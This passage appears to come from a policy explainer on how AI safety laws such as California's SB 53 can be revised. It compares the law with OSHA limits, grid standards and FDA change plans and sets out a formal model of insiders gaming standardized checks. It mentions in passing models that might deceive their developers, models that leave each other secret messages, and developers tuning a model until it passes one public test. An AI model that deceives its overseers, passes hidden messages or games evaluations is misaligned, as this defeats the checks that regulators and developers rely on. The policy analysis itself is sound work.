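The old limits seem to have lasted more because of the amount of proof needed to change them than because of industry opposition. OSHA describes broad support for the 1989 update from companies and unions, and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, still favored updating the limits in 2011. But the few who objected only had to persuade a court that OSHA's evidence was insufficient. OSHA had to defend every limit it wanted to change, while the old ones stayed in force by default.

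NIST can revise its framework more easily partly because the framework carries no penalties. If a court could fine a company for missing one of the framework's outcomes, companies would have much more reason to challenge a new edition, and NIST would have to defend its choices more carefully.

The grid standards show that rules backed by large fines can still change often. Most of the companies that could challenge a standard have had a chance to shape it and vote on it, so they have less to fight in court. They also share an interest in reliability, because one utility's mistake can black out its neighbors. But a process that relies on their agreement may leave out a duty most of them don't want, as the ten-year delay over cold weather suggests.

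In all three cases, the law made a voluntary text more binding but did not immediately make it stricter. OSHA copied the 1968 numbers, the first grid standards drew heavily on the industry's existing rules, and federal agencies received the same framework companies already used. Whether the text improved later depended on how hard it was to revise.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A frozen AI standard could become useless much faster than a frozen exposure limit, even if everything in it was right at the start, because AI models change within months. A concentration of n-hexane that damaged nerves in 1971 still does, so an exposure limit that was right then would still be right. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold less than 17 months after publishing the framework that defined it.

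Parts per million is still the right unit for measuring n-hexane in air, so only the limit needs to change. For AI, the unit itself, such as training computation, may become outdated. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models recommended that lawmakers be ready to replace the metrics behind their thresholds as well as update the numbers. None of these older cases shows how well a legal system replaces a metric.

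OSHA's burden of proof comes from a particular federal statute and how courts have read it. California's legislature can amend SB 53 without proving that a risk is significant or that a change is feasible for each company. If SB 53 goes out of date, the more likely causes are lobbying, the legislative calendar and a governor's veto. A future federal agency with power to set AI safety limits could face a burden much closer to OSHA's, depending on how Congress wrote its statute.

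The grid is a poor model for a different reason. Thousands of organizations own, operate or use it, and many utilities can recover compliance costs from customers through regulated prices. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they compete directly. If they voted on their own safety standards, two or three companies could block a proposal, and any of them might support a rule mainly because it hurt a rival. They do share some risks, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict regulation for all of them, but they depend on each other less than companies connected to the same grid do.

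These cases also include nothing quite like the duty at the center of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A frontier developer can more or less set the terms of its own safety framework and revise them with a published explanation, whereas an American factory can't do that with its legal limit for n-hexane. The text most likely to stay fixed under SB 53 is therefore the part the company didn't write, such as the definition of a critical safety incident.

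## How can a law let a safety framework change?

A law that adopts a safety framework has to settle who may change the framework afterwards. The legislature can keep that power or share it with an agency, a standards body or the companies. A rule that can be improved quickly can usually be weakened quickly too, so speed alone is a poor reason to prefer one of these arrangements.

### Fixed and moving references

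With a static reference to one fixed edition, legislators know exactly what they are adopting, but the text becomes outdated. If a state had required companies in 2023 to follow version 1.0 of the NIST AI RMF, those companies could have ignored the Generative AI Profile that NIST published the next year. Federal agencies must use static references because the Office of the Federal Register has to approve any outside document that an agency incorporates into a regulation, and its approval covers only one edition.

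A dynamic reference, like those in the Texas and Montana laws, keeps up with new editions of a framework but gives some lawmaking power to an outside body. American courts limit how much of that power a legislature can delegate, especially to a private body.

The leading federal case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some companies power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a revised system in which industry boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. It reasoned similarly in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a telephone subsidy program because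 its private administrator answered to a federal agency. So Congress could probably let an industry body draft AI safety standards, as NERC does for the electric grid, if an agency made the final decision.

Some state constitutions are stricter. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a private foundation's power to charge cotton growers for pest control. The court asked, among other things, whether a public agency reviewed the foundation's decisions and whether its members had a financial interest in them. A challenge to the Texas AI law on these grounds looks weak, because NIST is a public agency and the defense that mentions it is optional. A law that fined companies for ignoring the latest edition of ISO 42001 would be easier to challenge.

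ISO also sells its standards, so a rejected job applicant might have to pay to read what the law requires of an employer. Federal agencies may incorporate only documents that are "reasonably available" to the people affected, but those documents don't have to be free. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a model building code entered the public domain once towns had enacted it. Another appeals court ruled in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023) that a nonprofit could post incorporated standards online as fair use. Neither ruling requires publishers to post their standards. NIST's publications are free, which gives legislators a practical reason to prefer them.

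### What can change under SB 53 without a new law

The California Legislature gave companies most of the flexibility in SB 53. Companies must review their frameworks every year but update them only "as appropriate", so a company can change nothing after a review and still comply. The framework must describe what would trigger an update and how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. New NIST guidance therefore doesn't automatically change a company's duties, but the company has to explain how it deals with such guidance.

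The statute doesn't specify that the old version remains in force during the 30 days a company has to publish and explain a material change. Suppose a company drops its promise of outside testing on March 1, releases a model on March 2, and publishes the change on March 30. It could argue that it followed its current framework throughout. The transparency report due with the model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, so it might hint at the change, but the company's explanation would come four weeks after the release.

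The California Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". They don't cover "critical safety incident", the definition that caused the dispute over the Hugging Face attack. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it would review only comments received before June 1, 2026, a deadline seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

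SB 53 also directs the department to favor definitions that a company can apply before it starts training. This makes the law more predictable, but it favors measures such as training computation over measures of a model's capabilities, which nobody knows until the model exists.

The most carefully designed update clause lets developers follow federal incident-reporting standards instead of California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, breaking that standard violates California law. Because guidance documents qualify, voluntary federal guidance could become binding under state law on a developer that chose to follow it.

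If the federal standard later becomes too weak, the office must revoke the designation, a protection that Colorado's 2024 act lacked. But a company that has opted in could remain in compliance until the office acts, so the protection depends on officials noticing the change.

| Part of SB 53 | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| A company's own framework | The company, with published reasons |
| How often it summarizes the risks of internal use | The company, if the schedule is reasonable and it tells the state |
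| Which federal reporting rules count as equivalent | Office of Emergency Services |
| Which models and companies the law covers | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| What counts as a critical safety incident | Legislature, with no scheduled recommendations |
| The framework's ten subjects, deadlines and penalties | Legislature, with no scheduled recommendations |

### Letting an agency write the rules

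California twice considered giving officials more power. According to LegiPlex's summary, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation, starting by January 1, 2027. Under SB 53, the legislature will instead receive recommendations, with the first due by the same date.

Early drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general a narrower power, over the definition of a large developer. CSIS quotes a clause that would have required new legislation before the attorney general could cover developers that were less well funded or far behind the frontier. Both the power and the clause were later dropped.

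To satisfy opponents, legislators also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The limited rulemaking power that Arnold and Llerena favor would let an agency add kinds of incidents as new dangers appear and drop others once officials understand them well. This power should be easier to defend in court than a general mandate to make AI safe, and future officials hostile to the law could do less damage with it.

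Rulemaking can be slow. A California agency normally has to take comments for at least 45 days, and it has a year from its public notice to finish. It can adopt emergency rules within weeks, but these expire after 180 days unless it extends them or completes the ordinary process. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a new bill that would allow faster changes. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may spend on AI that improves itself, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter.

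### Two models and two compute thresholds

A common way to estimate the number of operations used in training is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. Suppose one company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Another company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion better-chosen tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24. Suppose also that the two models are equally good at hacking.

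| | Flagship model | Efficient model |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^24 |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | Above | Below |
| California threshold, 10^26 | Above | Below |
| Who can correct the result in the EU | European Commission, if the company shows that the model poses no systemic risk | European Commission, by designating the model |
| Who can correct the result in California | Legislature | Legislature |

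Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate the efficient model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers evidence such as test results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold for every model through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

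California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to have a framework only for their frontier models, so a smaller, efficient model is exempt no matter who built it. The law encourages but doesn't require incident reports about smaller models. Newsom criticized the same gap in SB 1047, and officials can't close it.

Fixed thresholds can also cover too much. CSIS points out that models trained with 10^26 operations might run for months without serious incidents while the frontier moves to 10^27. But if, for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a model that needed 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^25 in about 27 months.

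It is hard even to tell which models are above the threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only those two companies. The law probably covers more, since Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with it. Outside estimates can miss models whose developers publish little about their training, and the law also counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

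Designation fixes some of these problems but makes the law less predictable, because a company may not learn that the stricter rules apply until after it has built the model. Officials could also spare a favored domestic company or single out a foreign rival. Published criteria and a right to challenge the decision reduce this risk, and the EU's process has both.

### Reviews and expiry dates

A scheduled review makes officials look at a rule, but they don't have to change it. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the Department of Technology's recommendations as due every year with no end date, but the legislature could ignore all of them.

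Newsom's own review was faster and much broader. He ordered it in September 2026, and the state published the results on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. It also recommends independent testing during training and wider incident reporting, along with powers to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

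These are still only recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. A review that follows a serious incident evidently attracts more attention than one held every January, but no legislature should count on an incident happening when a review is needed.

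An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers, because the rule ends unless they renew it. This can remove a useful rule as easily as an outdated one. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because Congress didn't renew it. Opponents of an AI safety law with an expiry date could end it by blocking its renewal.

The effect of an expiry clause depends largely on which part of the law expires. Colorado's 2026 AI law will become stricter in 2030 if legislators do nothing, because companies will then lose the right to fix violations before being sued. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports on a planned federal bill from Representative Ro Khanna that uses a condition instead of a date, banning self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Inaction would leave the ban in place, but an administration friendly to the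 AI industry might accept weak safeguards to end it.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's change control plans let companies make certain planned changes to medical devices without another review. A frontier AI law could use the same method. A developer would submit its safety framework with a list of the changes it expected to make and the evidence each would require.

For example, a plan might let the company replace a biology test if the new test still flagged every model that the old one had flagged. The company could make that change in a day. But it would need the regulator's approval before raising the level of danger at which safeguards become necessary. Such a plan would prevent the quiet weakening that SB 53's 30-day clause seems to allow, without slowing ordinary improvements.

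California has no agency that approves safety frameworks, so the state would have to create one or expand an existing agency. The regulator would also need good tests. Software that reads X-rays can be tested against the correct answer, because doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a collapsed lung. It is much harder to establish whether a model would deceive its developer under conditions nobody has tried. And a plan written in 2025 probably wouldn't have covered models that leave each other secret messages.

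### How many models arrive before the rule changes?

Suppose that on July 1, 2026, officials discover that a threshold misses a dangerous kind of model, and that developers release a new generation every four months. The table shows how many generations would arrive before officials could respond under each design. The durations are rough and assume that each power already exists.

| Design | What has to happen | Months | New generations |
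|---|---|---|---|
| Company revises its framework | Rewrite and publish | 1 | 0 |
| Change approved in advance | Carry out the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Change missing from the approved plan | New approval | 6 | 1 |
| Quarterly adjustment | Wait for the next quarter | Up to 3 | 0 |
| EU designation of one model | Notify the company, hear its reply, decide | 3 | 0 |
| New EU threshold | Six months of drafting, three for objections | 9 | 2 |
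| California regulation | Six months of drafting, a year to finish | 18 | 4 |
| California statute | Bill in January 2027, in force January 2028 | 18 | 4 |
| Dynamic reference | Standards body revises its text | 16 or more | 4 or more |
| Static reference | Same revision, then a statute | 30 | 7 |
| Three-year expiry date | Law from January 2026 comes up for renewal | 30 | 7 |

The figure for standards bodies is how long NIST has spent so far on the AI RMF revision the White House ordered. A dynamic reference saves the time a legislature would take to adopt the new edition, but the standards body may take just as long to write it.

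Surprisingly, a regulation and a statute take equally long in this example. California's legislature meets every year, so the agency's main advantage is that it doesn't need to win a vote. Legislators can move faster with a two-thirds majority, which allows them to make a bill take effect immediately. A bill signed in April 2027 would then take effect after two new generations.

The count can make slow designs look worse than they are, because a broad rule, though less predictable, needs fewer updates than a precise one. For example, New York's abandoned ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks would have applied to every new generation of models without an amendment.

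### When more codification raises the risk

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, formally models how a later government might exploit rules it inherits. His subject is AI used by government agencies, so the model applies to company safety frameworks only by analogy. In the model, an agency uses AI to help make decisions and adopts standard checks to keep those decisions lawful. An autocratic leader then takes over and looks for abuses that will pass the checks.

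The model has three main variables. Scale, x, is the share of official decisions that go through the AI-assisted process. Codification, s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how standardized and repeatable the checks are. Safeguards, r, include limits on how many attempts officials can make, separation of evaluators from those who carry out decisions, and quick remedies for abuse.

Codification makes open lawbreaking easier to catch. It also gives insiders stable feedback, so they can revise an abusive decision until it passes. If F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, the total chance of democratic failure under the autocrat is

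F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs.

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without standardized checks, and η measures how much scale and codification add to it. Better safeguards lower both. More codification raises the total risk once

(1 − F₀)ηx > −dF₀/ds.

The left side is the extra help insiders get from a little more codification, and the right side is how much that codification still reduces open abuse.

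The following numbers are invented, with μ₀ set to zero, ηx set to 0.4, and open abuse becoming less likely according to F₀ = 0.4e^(−4s).

| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes the checks succeeds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 8% | 24% |
| 0.37 | 9% | 14% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 24% | 26% |
| 1 | 1% | 33% | 33% |

Total risk is lowest when the level of codification is about 0.37. If the government used AI for half as many decisions, this level would rise to about 0.53, so the same amount of codification can be harmful in one agency and helpful in another.

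This result depends on several assumptions, including that each further step of codification adds less deterrence against open abuse than the last and makes the checks easier for insiders to learn. If codification mainly removes gray areas from the law, the turning point may disappear. In an extension of the model, Peterson separates better records from more standardized checks and finds that better records always reduce the risk. He proposes ways to test the theory but has no data yet on whether governments behave this way.

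Separating records from checks is useful for AI safety law too. If a statute set one public test with one pass mark, a developer could keep adjusting its model until it passed, even if the model remained dangerous. Regulators could instead require complete test records while changing the questions regularly, as China's chatbot rules recommend. Secret tests, like those in Trump's June 2026 order, also make such adjustment harder, but they reduce outside scrutiny.

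### Who could weaken the rules?

Under SB 53, the quickest way to weaken a safety framework is for the company to rewrite it. As a simple safeguard, the law could let stricter commitments take effect immediately but delay weaker ones until, say, 60 days after the company publishes its reasons. The attorney general, employees and rival companies could then object before the company releases a model that the old framework would have held back. Companies might need an exception for emergencies, but the law would have to define it narrowly.

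The White House can weaken any state law that follows NIST's latest edition by ordering NIST to remove material. A good defense is a test like the one California's SB 53 applies to federal reporting rules. Other states could accept a new edition only if it is at least as strict as the last one, and keep the old edition in force until an official confirms that the new one meets this test.

A later attorney general or governor could also misuse rulemaking. Legislators can set minimum requirements in the statute that the agency can add to but not weaken. Those minimums wouldn't prevent the opposite abuse, in which a governor uses the proposed shutdown power to punish a company for political reasons. Quick court review, similar to the fast remedies in Peterson's model, would help.

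If a rule can only get stricter, the compute threshold may eventually cover many harmless models, and companies would still have to write reports about them. Legislators may also refuse to give an agency any new power if they expect its mistakes to be permanent. It would be better to allow loosening but require more evidence for it than for tightening, and to require that the evidence come from someone other than the company that benefits. OSHA had the opposite problem with its exposure limits, which were hard to tighten.
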